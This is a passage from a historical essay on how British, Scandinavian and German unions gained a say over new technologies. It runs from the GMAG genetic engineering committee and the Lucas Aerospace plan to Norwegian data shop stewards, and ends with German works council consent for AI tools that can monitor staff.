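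If GMAG put an experiment in Category I or II, the biologist could begin once she had its advice. For Category III or IV, an HSE inspector had to visit first, often with someone from GMAG. The inspectors interviewed the local safety committee and the employees' representatives, and asked them to keep monitoring the work. Their monitoring mattered because the HSE had only three specialist inspectors for genetic engineering in January 1979 and no fixed programme of return visits. By mid-February 1978 GMAG had received 102 proposals from 27 centres, with 31 in Category I, 40 in II, 27 in III and 4 in IV.

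For GMAG's first twenty months, laboratories sent in their plans voluntarily. The government wanted to make this compulsory, but the Health and Safety Commission, which oversaw the HSE, first proposed a legal definition of genetic manipulation so broad that it might have covered making yoghurt. ASTMS tried to write a better definition but also failed. From 1 August 1978, regulations required everyone, including companies and research students, to notify both GMAG and the HSE before starting an experiment.

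No regulation required laboratories to follow GMAG's advice, but ignoring it was risky. The HSE could prosecute under the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, and a court would probably have asked why the laboratory had disregarded the experts. Shirley Williams told MPs that the HSE would make sure laboratories sought and followed the advice. *Regulatory Oversight of the Use of Genetically Modified Organisms*, by Taylor, the secretary of the committee that later replaced GMAG, says that local safety committees were based on official guidance until 1989, when they became a legal duty. The 1978 regulations covered only the making of recombinant DNA, not the use of the resulting products.

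These rules were still broader than the American ones, which applied only to government-funded research. British companies had to describe their most valuable experiments to a committee that included trade unionists and people from other companies.

### Trade secrets and the duty to report back

Companies feared that sending a plan to GMAG would count as disclosing the invention, and an inventor who discloses too early can lose the right to a patent. They also feared leaks to competitors, because the six members from management and the unions might have connections with rival firms. All members had signed the Official Secrets Act, but that law covered the government's information and did little to protect a private company's.

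When notification was still voluntary, some companies were reluctant to take part. GMAG held talks with Beecham, Glaxo, ICI, Pfizer, Searle, Wellcome and the drug industry's association. It also had to consider that multinational firms might move their research abroad.

The TUC's nominees accepted that some information had to stay confidential, but refused to sign anything that could compromise their duty to their members. A representative who had signed and then learned from a secret proposal that technicians were at risk would have to choose between breaking that promise and leaving the technicians in danger. Works councils face the same conflict. German and Dutch law handles it by giving them access to company secrets and binding them to confidentiality.

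GMAG's chairman, Sir Gordon Wolstenholme, asked a sub-committee to find a solution. Ten of its fourteen members worked for drug and chemical companies. On 16 December 1977 GMAG adopted a special procedure for a six-month trial. A company or an academic could request special treatment for a proposal, and the chairman decided whether it was sensitive enough. Members with a conflicting interest then had to withdraw and received none of the papers. Everyone else could see the papers only after signing a declaration to keep them confidential unless the proposer gave permission. GMAG also obtained an assurance that showing it a proposal would not endanger a patent.

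The TUC's nominees abstained from the vote and did not sign, so the new procedure shut them out of the sensitive cases. On 20 January 1978 the Labour MP Arthur Lewis asked Shirley Williams by what authority Wolstenholme had "banned" them. She replied that the procedure was experimental, that the full group would still consider most proposals and that the TUC had not complained to her (Hansard, 1978).

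The boycott soon collapsed. On 1 March she told another MP that three of the four nominees had signed and had discussed sensitive proposals at the meeting of 16 February (Hansard, 1978). The nominees had little to gain by holding out, because GMAG could advise on a proposal without them. Their refusal delayed nobody and only ensured that no trade unionist saw the papers. They might have had more power if the group had needed their votes, or if all four had threatened to resign in public.

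Part of their concern was later resolved. When GMAG gained full legal status in the summer of 1978, its members came under a section of the 1974 act that let them disclose the group's business if health was at risk, according to Huzair. But they still had to withdraw if they had a conflict of interest. A parliamentary committee that examined the scheme in 1978 and 1979 objected that it created "apparently first and second class members". Shirley Williams defended the compromise as "probably the furthest any country has gone" in regulating private research in such an advanced field.

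Russell largely agrees with her. Few proposals went through the special procedure, and he argues that trade unionists were unlikely to assess the technical details anyway. In his view, they could at least guarantee to their members that someone had assessed a proposal, whether or not they had seen it themselves. This is a weak defence of excluding them, because a technician gains little from the assurance of a representative who has not read the proposal. Staff representatives may also notice practical problems, such as a shortage of trained people, without expertise in genetics.

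### Looser controls and the end of GMAG

Scientists became less worried about the hazards as they gained experience. In recollections published by the European Molecular Biology Organization (EMBO), John Tooze describes a workshop at Ascot in early 1978 as a turning point. Once the participants accepted that it was safer to study a virus's genes inside *E. coli*, it became hard to argue that genes from other sources were especially dangerous.

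In November 1978 GMAG published a new scheme, initiated by the biologist Sydney Brenner. Where possible, GMAG's members would put numbers on the risks of each experiment before choosing a category. The unions remained committed to GMAG's controls, while employers wanted the same rules as their American competitors, whose rules were already getting looser. By March 1979 GMAG's criteria were very close to the American guidelines.

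The unions lost influence when the chairman changed in January 1979. Wolstenholme had tended to wait while the union nominees consulted the people they represented. His successor, Sir William Henderson, promised scientists fewer delays and refused to give the unions time to consult. The nominees kept their seats and votes, but they now had to respond to proposals without first finding out what laboratory staff thought.

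The Conservatives won the general election in May. Mark Carlisle, the new Education Secretary, had earlier expressed faith in experts and unease about union representatives on bodies like GMAG, but he did not remove them. The government abolished the whole group in 1984. According to Hansard, a minister justified the decision by saying that experts increasingly agreed that the hazards, "though real, are less than had been feared", and that the growth of large industrial processes called for different arrangements.

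An Advisory Committee on Genetic Manipulation, under the Health and Safety Commission, took over GMAG's work. In 1979, the drug industry's association and ICI had asked for something similar, a professional committee under the safety authorities. The new committee had representatives of employers and employees but, Huzair reports, none from public interest groups. The unions outlasted the public's representatives, probably because the government now treated genetic engineering as a workplace safety issue.

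Accounts differ on why the controls were relaxed. Taylor credits calm consideration of the evidence from around the world. The historian Susan Wright (2016) argues in *Molecular Politics in a Global Economy* that governments, companies, scientists and parts of the public settled the matter by pressing their interests, not by resolving the technical problems. Both explanations can be partly right. The early fears proved exaggerated for ordinary laboratory work, but evidence about hazards cannot explain why a chairman would stop union nominees from consulting their members.

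### Did the union members change decisions?

Huzair concludes that the unions "briefly, but strongly" influenced GMAG's direction until 1978. The main evidence is Wolstenholme's willingness to wait for them, which shows that they could slow a decision. It does not show that they moved an experiment into a stricter category or stopped one. British rules required more physical containment than American ones, but Sir Robert Williams's working party had set that standard before any trade unionist joined GMAG.

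It is hard to know more because GMAG worked in private. The geneticist Robert Pritchard complained in 1979 that it reached its decisions "with all the openness of a papal enclave", whereas the American advisory committee met in public. Secrecy protected the companies, but it also prevented laboratory staff from seeing whether their representatives had raised or won any arguments.

There is better evidence that the union members made GMAG's decisions acceptable to others. The working party had recommended a broad membership so that the group would "command the respect of the public as well as of the scientific community". Russell thinks the broad membership achieved this, and that trust in the representatives and union support prevented wider concern in Britain. The American committee later reserved at least a fifth of its places for people who knew about subjects such as law, public attitudes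 and occupational health, a change he credits to GMAG's example.

The unions had wanted a national committee, representation on it and a way to act before anyone was hurt, and they got all three in return for supporting GMAG. Inspectors questioned staff before hazardous work began, which gave technicians a practical say that did not depend on how the unions' nominees voted. GMAG also had a reason to avoid a public quarrel with the unions, at least while a Labour government was in office, because it needed their approval to look legitimate.

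Events at a similar committee suggest why outsiders can be useful. The Dangerous Pathogens Advisory Group, which oversaw work with known disease organisms, had only experts as members. In 1976 it sent an inspector to a smallpox laboratory at Birmingham University. The inspector and the laboratory's head, both virologists, spent most of the visit discussing smallpox research. The inspector overlooked the lack of an airlock, a shower and changing facilities because he trusted the head's reputation. In August 1978 a photographer who worked at the university caught smallpox and died.

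ASTMS obtained and published the confidential report on the outbreak, which brought the failed inspection to public attention. That December the government offered the unions one seat on the committee. No one can know whether a trade unionist on the committee would have prevented the death, but someone from outside virology would have had less reason to defer to a respected virologist. The union achieved more by publishing the report than a committee member bound to secrecy could have.

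The government did not extend the model much further. In February 1979, Hoyle asked for union representatives on the committee that distributed money to universities. Shirley Williams replied that its members served as individuals, not as representatives (Hansard, 1979). A Conservative minister later rejected a request to reorganise the pesticides committee along GMAG's lines (Hansard, *Advisory Committee on Pesticides*).

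Even at the height of their influence, the union members had no say over what genetic engineering was used for. Mark Richmond, a bacteriologist on GMAG, told MPs that the group had agreed early on not to consider either the scientific merit of a proposal or the social consequences of the science. By one account, the MPs were visibly shaken. Companies had also chosen their direction before GMAG existed. In June 1975, ICI announced that it had completed a high-security laboratory at Runcorn in Cheshire to engineer microbes for industry, with possible uses from refining ores to making hormones (Dixon, 1975, *The superbugs*). GMAG could later tell ICI how to contain those microbes, but had no say in whether they were worth making.

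## Lucas Aerospace: engineers and shop stewards draw up their own product plan

Unlike the members of GMAG, union representatives at Lucas Aerospace, a British maker of aircraft equipment, wanted to discuss what their work was for. In January 1976, they presented a plan to the press for about 150 other products the company could make, from kidney machines to a bus that could run on railway lines.

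### Designers and machinists on one committee

Lucas Aerospace made generators, flight controls and fuel systems for aircraft such as Concorde and the Tornado, a military jet. About half of its work was military. Its workforce fell from 18,000 in 1970 to about 13,000 in 1974, according to *The Lucas Aerospace workers' campaign* (Elliott, 1977). David Elliott, a physicist at the Open University, advised the workers, so he knew the campaign well and was on their side.

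The workers belonged to thirteen unions and worked at seventeen sites. Each union negotiated separately, and the company preferred to deal with one site at a time. In response, the shop stewards, whom union members elect to represent them at work, formed a "combine" committee that covered every site and union. Each site had one vote, and the committee could only advise the stewards at each factory. The committee proved useful in 1972, when Lucas locked out its Burnley workers in a pay dispute. They occupied the factory and won with help from the other sites, as Smith recounts in *Socially Useful Production*.

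About 2,000 of the workers were engineers, designers, draughtsmen and technicians. Many people in such jobs saw themselves as professionals and kept away from unions. But managers were starting to time designers' work and split it into small tasks, and they wanted shift work to keep expensive computers in use. *Alternative plans and revolutionary strategy* (Albury, 1979), a Marxist critique of the plan, argues that such changes made technical staff more militant. Mike Cooley, who became the plan's best-known advocate, was a senior designer and chaired the local branch of TASS, the technical staff's union, according to UPI's *Mike Cooley*.

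The designers could work out whether a new product was feasible. The manual workers knew what the machines could do and could stop parts from moving between factories. A research laboratory has plenty of people like the designers but may have few who could stop deliveries within days by refusing to work.

### How they drew up the plan

In November 1974, about 33 members of the committee met Tony Benn, the Labour Industry Secretary, to discuss nationalising the company. Benn warned them that the government might cut more military projects and suggested that they think about other products. He described the meeting in his diary as "one of the most inspiring meetings I have ever attended" (quoted in McLoughlin, 2017, *Socially Useful Production in the Defence Industry*).

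The committee first wrote to 180 outside experts, universities, unions and other organisations asking for ideas, and three replied, by Smith's count. Elliott suggested renewable energy and energy saving. Meredith Thring of Queen Mary College proposed machines that people could operate remotely, and Richard Fletcher of North East London Polytechnic proposed the road-rail vehicle.

The workforce had far more to offer. Stewards handed out a questionnaire, which got people talking about their plant's equipment, skills and organisation of work. Each site set up a project team, and the committee sent the teams technical reviews of fields such as energy, transport and medicine. The finished plan filled at least five volumes of about 200 pages each and included market analysis and an inventory of the company's people and machines.

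The committee chose products by several criteria:

- The product had to suit the skills and equipment that Lucas already had.
- It had to meet a need in the community. The stewards asked possible customers, local groups and trades councils, which bring together unions in a town, what people lacked.
- It had to pass an environmental assessment.
- About half of the products had to be profitable. The rest could be useful things that would lose money at current prices.

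These criteria ruled out some fashionable ideas. The committee did not want to make small windmills for individual homes, for example, because only people with money to spare would buy them. It preferred energy systems for whole housing estates.

The committee also worried that Lucas would take the profitable ideas and drop the others, so it gave management only an outline with twelve products. It chose products that several sites would have to cooperate to make, which made it harder for the company to give work to one factory and set it against the rest.

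The plan also proposed that designers and shop-floor workers form joint teams, and that the company retrain people when orders were short instead of dismissing them.

The stewards wanted to protect jobs and to make useful things. Because the plan served both aims, it is hard to tell how much they would have given up to make useful things. They called cuts in defence spending "both inevitable and desirable", even though such cuts threatened their jobs. Protecting jobs also gave them no reason to include products that would lose money. But they expected Lucas to remain mainly an aerospace company, and McLoughlin concludes that they cared more about controlling production than about disarmament.

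### How far the products got

The road-rail vehicle had rubber wheels and could climb steeper slopes than a train. A railway built for it would need less levelling of the ground, which could save poor countries a lot of money. The committee and the polytechnic built and tested a prototype, but Lucas never manufactured it.

The heat pump came closest to official adoption. It heats a house efficiently by moving heat from a cold place to a warmer one, as a refrigerator does. In July 1976 more than 200 Lucas workers and several local managers attended a meeting about the plan in Burnley, where the managers hinted that new products were long overdue. Two months later the Burnley managers agreed to a development programme, which led to two gas-powered prototypes tested in council houses in Milton Keynes. Full production, which would have needed other sites, including the electronics factory in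 Birmingham, never happened.

Some proposals were for existing products that too few people used. One was the retarder, an electromagnetic brake that slows a coach without overheating its ordinary brakes. In the 1979 Commons debate recorded in UK Parliament's *Lucas Aerospace*, the Labour MP Bob Cryer read out the plan's claim that only a tenth of Britain's 75,000 buses and coaches had one. He also reminded MPs of a coach crash in Yorkshire that had killed 32 people.

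### Why nobody had to discuss it

The company replied in April 1976 that jobs would be safest if Lucas concentrated on what it did best, and that civil and military aircraft were socially useful too. It offered to discuss some of the ideas site by site, through its existing arrangements for consulting staff. Some stewards wanted to accept, while others thought the offer would split the workforce. *The Engineer*, a conservative trade magazine, accused Lucas of having "scuttled potentially profitable ideas as well as a peaceful future".

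Many stewards believed the directors would rather lose a profitable product than let workers choose it. This is hard to prove, but the heat pump fits their theory, since Lucas allowed work on it when local managers were in charge. Brian Salisbury, one of the stewards, says in Science for the People's *The Lucas Plan* that the company rightly saw a threat to its "right to manage". Lucas could refuse to meet the committee, so it did not need the American doctrine that puts such decisions outside bargaining.

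The company had a convenient reason to refuse, since it recognised the individual unions but not the committee. It said that talks with the committee would undermine existing procedures. The committee turned to the government, but Benn had moved to the Department of Energy in 1975, and his successors were less keen on shop stewards. Gerald Kaufman, a minister at the Department of Industry, told the committee to use "the accepted trade union machinery". This meant the Confederation of Shipbuilding and Engineering Unions, which handled the industry's dealings with ministers. In April 1978 the Confederation also declined to recognise the committee, saying that its constitution made no provision for such bodies.

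National union officials had reasons to exclude the committee. It brought together members of rival unions and went to employers and ministers without asking the officials first. When the TUC encouraged the committee to approach the company again, one union complained that the TUC had bypassed official union channels, and the TUC apologised.

TASS was less consistent. In 1976 its negotiators included some of the plan's ideas in a pay claim and asked Lucas to make 40 percent more kidney machines. The union's general secretary later said in a circular that the plan was not TASS policy and had failed to win support at a national conference. According to Albury, the general secretary also said the union should not spend time or money on it.

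Ministers also had practical objections. Les Huckfield, another minister at the Department of Industry, argued in 1977 that a large move from military to civil work would take about five years. Companies would have to win new markets, perhaps at the expense of workers elsewhere, and Britain might lose defence exports worth some £850 million a year. These serious difficulties were reasons to study the plan carefully, and the department had ways to make Lucas do so. It was discussing a planning agreement with the company, a voluntary deal under which firms shared their plans with the government and unions in return for aid. It also promised about £8 million towards new factories in Liverpool and Bradford. Cryer complained that the department had arranged this without consulting the committee, and Huckfield replied that such talks were normally confidential.

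Lucas managers did not discuss the plan with the stewards for three years, and their first discussion took place in a television studio. In February 1979 the government brought the company and the unions together, but Smith reports that the meeting made little progress. The Conservatives won the election that May and had no interest in the idea.

### What the plan won without a right to be considered

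The stewards had more success when they defended a product that Lucas already made. In 1975, before the plan was finished, the company wanted to stop making ball screws for industrial machines at Hemel Hempstead, which would have eliminated 480 jobs. Ball screws turn rotation into precise straight-line movement. The stewards argued in a 40-page market study that demand was growing and that managers had left orders unanswered for months. They also banned overtime and threatened to take over the factory and keep it running. Management gave in, and nobody lost their job.

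In the same year, the loss of a Tornado contract threatened two-thirds of the 400 jobs at Marston Green in Birmingham. The stewards quickly drew up a small plan for telecommunications equipment and remote-controlled machines. The company instead found work making control panels for a Soviet supersonic airliner.

The full plan was first tested in February 1977, when Lucas announced about 1,100 redundancies. Workers banned overtime and refused to move certain parts, and by November none of the redundancies had taken place. But the company later announced that it would close sites in Liverpool, Bradford and Coventry. Albury counts 1,500 jobs lost on Merseyside out of 2,000 under threat, and says that government money, not alternative products, saved the rest.

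Albury thinks the plan distracted the committee from building its strength. In his view, workers who cannot win a pay rise have little chance of winning control over products. The surviving stewards reply that the plan raised morale and brought them public support. The delay in 1977 is some evidence for their view, but the plan's effect cannot be separated from that of the overtime ban.

Refusing to work is also a better way to stop something than to start it. An overtime ban can make a closure expensive, but it cannot easily make managers design, finance and sell a product they do not believe in. The plan gave MPs and journalists a definite alternative to redundancy, and it gave workers something to agree on before the next round of cuts. But it could not force Lucas to estimate the cost of even one product. The stewards did not even have the right, which Dutch works councils have, to be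 told why their advice was rejected, so the company could avoid an argument it might have lost.

The alliance between technical and manual workers was also vulnerable. In the summer of 1977, according to the committee's newspaper, Lucas gave meeting facilities to a rival committee of manual workers from five sites. Lucas dismissed Cooley in 1981, even though five years of publicity had made him widely known.

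### Was it commercially sound?

*The Engineer* praised the stewards for "a great deal of detailed economic and technical homework". Grahame Thompson was less convinced when he reviewed a history of the plan in *Marxism Today* in 1983, and McLoughlin regards his critique as perhaps the most considered. Thompson thought the committee had proposed too many products for a company spread over so many sites, and should have picked a few products that would sell. He also pointed out that a working prototype does not show that a product will make money. He asked why arms were not socially useful, given that a country may need to defend itself and Britain was good at making them.

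The stewards did not accept profit as the only test. They expected the health service, local councils and other public bodies to buy many of the products, so the plan depended on the government moving money from defence to civilian spending. Kidney machines could then be as secure a business as fighter parts, but without that money Lucas would have been making things people needed with nobody to pay for them.

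Even the plan's supporters claimed only modest commercial prospects for it. Sydney Tierney, a Labour MP who had worked with the stewards for over three years, told the Commons that they thought one or two of the 150 products could succeed commercially. He had long been asking for a feasibility study, but in 1979 Huckfield promised only to pass on the request.

Heat pumps and hybrid cars, which the plan also proposed, have since become large industries, which suggests that the stewards were good at spotting useful technology. But Lucas may not have been able to sell these products at a profit in 1976, when fuel prices, components and public policy were different. A proper study of the twelve selected products would have cost little compared with the redundancies, and without one neither side could prove its case.

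### What outlived it

Workers at other companies copied the method, including at the arms manufacturer Vickers, where management also resisted. In 1978, the Centre for Alternative Industrial and Technological Systems opened at a London polytechnic to continue the work. Cooley won the Right Livelihood Award in 1981 and gave the prize money to the committee.

The ideas got their best chance after Labour won control of the Greater London Council that year. Rustin, in *Lessons of the London Industrial Strategy*, calls alternative plans and production for social need key to left-wing city councils' economic thinking. London's council set up an enterprise board to create jobs, and Cooley became the board's technology director, according to Right Livelihood. The board soon opened Technology Networks, which STEPS Centre (2014) describes as community workshops with shared machine tools. Londoners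 could develop products there without first persuading an employer.

The workshops still needed someone to pay for them. Margaret Thatcher's government abolished the council in 1986, and the surviving projects kept going mostly by turning to small businesses and training. Some of the movement's methods spread into participatory design, in which the people who will use a system help to design it. Smith thinks companies adapted these methods to their own needs rather than workers'. Holtwell (2018) suggested the Lucas plan as a model for technology workers who object to products designed to hold people's attention for advertisers.

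## Norway and Sweden: unions with their own computer experts

The Lucas stewards had engineers among their members. The Norwegian Iron and Metal Workers' Union, the largest in Norway, was much less confident about dealing with computers and numerically controlled machines when they reached its members' factories in the late 1960s. In 1971 it got researchers to study the new systems on its behalf. Within a few years, employers across Norway had agreed to train union representatives in computing.

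### An inventor goes to the unions

Kristen Nygaard and Ole-Johan Dahl designed the programming language Simula at the Norwegian Computing Center, a research institute. Companies in Norway and Sweden began using Simula in 1965 to simulate their operations and find more efficient ways to run them. Nygaard saw that these simulations would change what workers did, how fast and with whom, mostly for the worse.

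He recalls in *How many basic choices do we really make?* that he wanted each study to look for the best arrangement twice, once by management's goals and once by the employees', and to give both sides the results. The companies that paid for the studies did not take him seriously. He could not "disinvent Simula", so in early 1967 he offered to help the unions build their own knowledge of computing.

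Nygaard joined a discussion group of trade unionists from factories, offices, transport and hotels. The group decided not to give members the same courses as programmers and managers, because those courses took management's aims for granted. In 1970 the metalworkers' congress resolved to resist systems that treated people as "a mechanical and programmable production factor". Where managers would not cooperate, the union would carry out its own studies.

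The union applied to the state research council for money, and the council passed the application to a committee that met in the employers' association's building. In a history of Norwegian computer policy, Elgsaas and Hegna report that the association distrusted the computing centre's "radical researchers" and tried to move the project to a technical institute in Trondheim. The union's leader, Leif Skau, refused to move it. The state paid for the research, and a committee led by Skau directed it. In *The Trade Unions*, Nygaard and Bergo (1975) called it the first major research project in Norway that a union had conducted without the employers. Even so, the companies let the researchers see all the information about planning and computer systems at four plants. Nygaard attributes this to the strength of Norwegian unions.

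### Why a report did not count as a result

The researchers first planned a conventional study, in which they would examine the systems at the four plants, ask workers what they wanted from them and write guidelines for the union. The union's national board liked the plan, but over the summer of 1971 Nygaard became uneasy. He worried that two researchers would learn a great deal on the members' behalf and that the stewards might not read their reports. The interviews would not help much either, because the workers did not yet know enough about the systems to say what they wanted.

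That autumn the researchers asked the steering committee to change the plan and redefine a result as something the union did, locally or nationally, because of the project. A report would be useful only if it led to such an action. The researchers insisted on a vote, and the committee agreed unanimously.

After that, the local unions did much of the work. The researchers wrote them a textbook, which was ready in May 1972. About 30 members at each plant then split into groups of six to eight, chose their own questions and wrote most of the reports, with the researchers advising them. The groups presented their findings to the other members, who made the important decisions in the union's usual way.

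The local union at the Hydraulikk plant in Brattvåg drew up a programme for its dealings with the company. The union at NEBB, an electrical firm in Oslo, studied the company's organisation, control systems and working conditions, and members at a bicycle factory in Sandnes looked at plans for a new production building. The fourth group, at the Kongsberg arms factory, evaluated a new production control system. Nygaard writes that one local union, apparently the one at Kongsberg, got such a system changed in several important ways. The project covered how factories planned and controlled work, not the weapons made at Kongsberg.

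About 120 people had helped produce eight reports by the time the project ended in 1973. Unions of office workers and chemical workers later ran similar projects. Nygaard and his colleagues tried to make sure that nobody became indispensable. When the Danish unions' school asked for a course, two Danish researchers told Nygaard to stay away, except perhaps on the last day. He disliked hearing this, but he agreed that Danish unions should work with Danish researchers.

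### The national agreement on computer systems

In 1974, the tyre manufacturer Viking-Askim wanted a new computer system to control production. The local union asked Nygaard to help in its talks with the company. The talks led to what Elgsaas and Hegna call the world's first data agreement, which gave employees a right to information and a role in designing, introducing and using such systems. Less than a year later, the union confederation LO and the employers' confederation N.A.F. signed a national agreement.

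They revised it in 1978. The text from LO and N.A.F. (1978) covers computer systems that companies use to plan and carry out work or to store data about employees. It contains these main duties:

- The company must consider the social effects of a system, such as changes in employment and in contact between people, along with the technical and financial ones.
- It must inform the shop stewards as early as possible, so that they can give their views before it puts a decision into effect. The information must be clear to people without specialist knowledge.
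- Employees whom a project directly affects should take part in it as far as practical. This is only a recommendation, but the agreement assumes that the company will give them the time and make up any lost earnings.
- Employees may choose a special representative, who became known as a data shop steward. The company must make sure that this person gets training in computer technology, and must give them access to all documentation on the programs and machines.
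- The company may not collect personal data without a good business reason, and must write its rules for storing and using the data together with the stewards.

The data shop steward was the most original part. Workers had long complained that the employers' computer experts could not talk to them or understand their problems. Now they could ask an elected colleague who had read the documentation and taken a course. LO and N.A.F.'s *Basic Agreement of 1978* (1978), the general agreement that the computer agreement builds on, allowed these stewards in addition to the normal number, so a local union did not have to give up another representative. Norway had about 2,000 data shop stewards by the early 1990s, according to Nygaard.

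The stewards had access to documents, but their legal power over new systems was limited. A company could choose a system before telling them, as long as it told them before putting the decision into effect. If they objected, they could ask LO and N.A.F. to step in, but they had no right to block the system. They also could not strike over it, because the Basic Agreement ruled out stoppages while a collective agreement was in force. They had some informal power, since employees who dislike a system may use it badly or avoid it.

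LO and N.A.F. (1982) extended the agreement to automation and other major technological changes. The new version also let stewards consult outside experts at the company's expense, but only through LO and with management's consent. An employer could therefore veto an expert who might find fault with its plans. German law is more generous because it now presumes that a works council needs an expert to assess AI.

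The Labour government wrote similar duties into the Working Environment Act of 1977, which applied to every enterprise in Norway, including those without a collective agreement. Under the act, workers and their representatives "shall take part in designing" the systems that plan and control their work. LO had close ties to the Labour Party, and the member of parliament who led work on the bill had been a local metalworkers' leader at a shipyard.

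### From DEMOS to UTOPIA

Martin describes in *Unions, the Quality of Work, and Technological Change in Sweden* how Swedish unions also came to see influence over technology as essential to better jobs. In 1975 Swedish researchers started DEMOS, a project on democratic planning and control at work. They helped local unions at a locomotive repair shop, a newspaper, a metal factory and a department store investigate their employers' plans and prepare for negotiations. Pelle Ehn, who worked on DEMOS, writes in *Scandinavian Design* that it and Nygaard's project belong to the same tradition of research committed to industrial democracy.

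The local unions usually reacted to a system that a supplier had already designed. They could ask for more training or a different division of tasks, but the software allowed little else. The next step was to try to design the software.

The Nordic Graphic Workers' Union started UTOPIA in 1981 because it wanted tools that would preserve and improve its members' skilled jobs. They put newspaper pages together by hand, and computers were about to take over the work. According to Bauhaus Dessau, the Swedish Centre for Working Life provided the money, the computer supplier Liber provided technical support, and two newspapers took part, *Aftonbladet* in Sweden and *Information* in Denmark. These were unusually friendly partners, since the Swedish state owned Liber, *Aftonbladet* was a Social Democratic paper and *Information* belonged to its own staff.

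Graphic workers struggled to say what they wanted from machines that did not exist yet, and technical diagrams did not help much. The team therefore set up a laboratory for trying out the work. *Co-operative Design* describes its wooden mice, cardboard laser printer and mock-up menus. A typographer would lay out a page with these props, pointing at a paper screen while someone else changed the sheets to show how the computer would respond. If the typographer couldn't check a headline without losing sight of the rest of the page, for example, the group could draw a new screen and try again within minutes. The workers could judge an idea by doing their own job, without anyone having to write a program first.

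UTOPIA mainly produced requirements for page layout and image processing, in cooperation with Liber's development project, TIPS. The team also wrote about 20 reports on technology, work organisation and the working environment, and about 50,000 union members received its final newsletter.

The tools did not spread commercially, probably for two reasons. First, the union had found public money and a willing supplier, but it had no way to make newspapers want the tools. *Designing Democracy* points out that companies developing technology usually pursued efficiency, while UTOPIA pursued skills and good work. A publisher buying computers to save on typographers' wages had little reason to choose a system designed to keep typographers. Second, layout software for the Apple Macintosh went on sale in 1985, as the project ended, and people could soon make up pages on a fairly cheap office computer.

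### Did the agreements work?

Elgsaas and Hegna conclude that Norwegian workplaces introduced computers in the 1970s and 1980s mostly without conflict, largely because of the unions' involvement and the 1977 act. Knut Elgsaas sat on the steering committee of the metalworkers' project, so he was judging his own work. Norwegian employers and unions also cooperated on many other things, which may explain both the agreements and the lack of conflict. A lack of conflict is also hard to interpret, because stewards who are well informed but powerless may not cause any.

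Nygaard thought Norway had few, if any, systems used to spy on their users, and he linked this to the unions' right to negotiate over privacy. A data protection act that parliament passed in 1978 may also have helped.

Hammer, Ingebrigtsen and colleagues (1994) studied change projects in Norwegian organisations and found that neither the amount nor the form of participation contributed to their success. Outside pressure, the need to change to survive and the flexibility of both sides mattered more. Participation did not reduce resistance to change either. The study did not test the computer agreement, and a project can succeed without giving workers any influence. But the findings count against the common argument that employers should welcome participation because it makes change smoother.

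A more basic criticism is that workers influenced how companies introduced systems but seldom what the systems were for. Howard and Schneider's *Worker Participation in Technological Change* describes how managers invite users to help with a new system, because users know the work and may resist a system that ignores it, but still set the limits. In one relatively advanced method, which Enid Mumford developed with the Digital Equipment Corporation, workers redesigned their own department, but a management committee decided what they could consider. The paper contrasts this with negotiation, in which groups with different interests bargain over who gains and who loses. The Norwegian stewards had training and answered to the members who elected them, so they were better placed to negotiate than Mumford's design groups, but the company still decided whether to buy a system and why.

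*Bargaining and participation in Norway* argues that the laws and institutions of the 1970s survived while their aim shifted from democracy to productivity. This shift may be smaller than it sounds, because employees were already expected to help with "reducing production costs" under the 1978 Basic Agreement.

Supporters can reply that the design of a system matters a great deal to someone who uses it all day, and that some of the rules did concern purpose. Under the 1982 agreement, companies had to define what each computer system was for and discuss any other use with the stewards first. A company could not start using a scheduling system to measure individual workers without that discussion. The Basic Agreement went further and covered products. If product development or a large investment was of substantial importance to the employees, the company had to bring it to a works council before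 deciding. The council could only advise, and its members had to keep the information secret if the company asked.

These rules do not fully answer the criticism, because the computer agreement gave rights to the people who worked with a system, not to those who made it. Nygaard himself had disliked how companies were using his invention. The agreement gave factory workers some say over those uses, but it would not have helped a programmer who objected to what customers did with Simula.

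### Applying the old rules to AI

LO and NHO, the successor to N.A.F., negotiated a new Basic Agreement in November 2025 for 2026 through 2029. LO and NHO's *Protokoll fra forhandlingene om revisjon av Hovedavtalen LO-NHO* (2025), which lists the changes, contains no amendment to the technology agreement and does not mention AI. Other agreements for the same period also cover technology. The engineers' agreement, NHO and NITO's *Hovedavtale mellom NHO NITO, 2026-2029* (2026), has a chapter on the use and development of technology. *Hovedavtale/Parallellavtale 2026-2029* (2026) still has a section called "computer-based systems", the term that LO and N.A.F. used in 1978.

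The rules are broad enough to cover AI without naming it. If a company wants to use a language model to assign shifts, the model is a computer system for planning work, so the employees' representatives are entitled to hear about it early and in plain language. Documentation is harder to get. The 1978 agreement assumed that the employer had it, but a company that rents a model from a foreign supplier may know very little about how the model was trained. The Why Not Lab's *Samstyring av KI på arbeidsplassen*, a guide for stewards and employers, puts transparency, purchasing and supplier contracts first among its eight themes. This is sensible because the company has the most power to demand information before it signs.

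Some unions and employers have written separate texts on AI. *Protokoll fra de innledende forhandlingene om overenskomstrevisjon 2024* (2024) records negotiations between Spekter, an employers' association, and YS Spekter, a group of unions. Its annex on AI opens with the large productivity gains they expect.

Norwegian workers have had a legal right to help design workplace technologies for almost fifty years, but companies and unions do not seem to be applying it much to AI, at least offshore. Havtil, which regulates safety in the Norwegian oil and gas industry, told the industry's safety forum in November 2025 that it had found only limited efforts since 2022 to strengthen workers' participation in developing and using technologies such as AI. *Arbeidstakermedvirkning i utvikling og bruk av nye teknologier som KI* (Bergh, 2026) records that the regulator then asked the forum's members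 what they were doing about this, and when and how workers should take part.

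## Works councils and worker directors in German software and Dutch drug research

Norwegian shop stewards could read the documentation for a new computer system but could not stop their employer from using it. A German works council can block a system that is able to monitor staff, at least until an arbitration panel decides. German and Dutch employees also have some say, though a weaker one, in larger decisions such as whether a company keeps a research laboratory open.

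### Why so much software needs the council's consent

Section 87(1) no. 6 of Germany's *Works Constitution Act* requires the works council's consent for "technical devices designed to monitor the behaviour or performance of the employees". The Federal Labour Court has long interpreted "designed" to mean only that a device is suitable for monitoring, whatever the employer intends, as the law firm Noerr explains in *Can the works council act as an employer?* (2021). Most workplace software records who did what and when, so the rule covers email, shared documents and customer databases.

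The court treats this as a right of defence. For example, if an employer decides to record working time electronically, the council has a say in how the system records it.

Some employers think the courts have gone too far. The law firm Luther complains that some councils obstruct new software just to exercise their rights, with no benefit to staff or the company. This surely happens, but a council cannot tell whether a log is harmless until someone explains what it records and who can read it, so some delay is unavoidable if the right is to have any effect.

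### One purchase, from notice to arbitration

Suppose a German software company with 900 employees wants to buy an AI assistant that suggests code. The supplier provides a page showing how many suggestions each programmer accepts. The managers say they will never look at the page.

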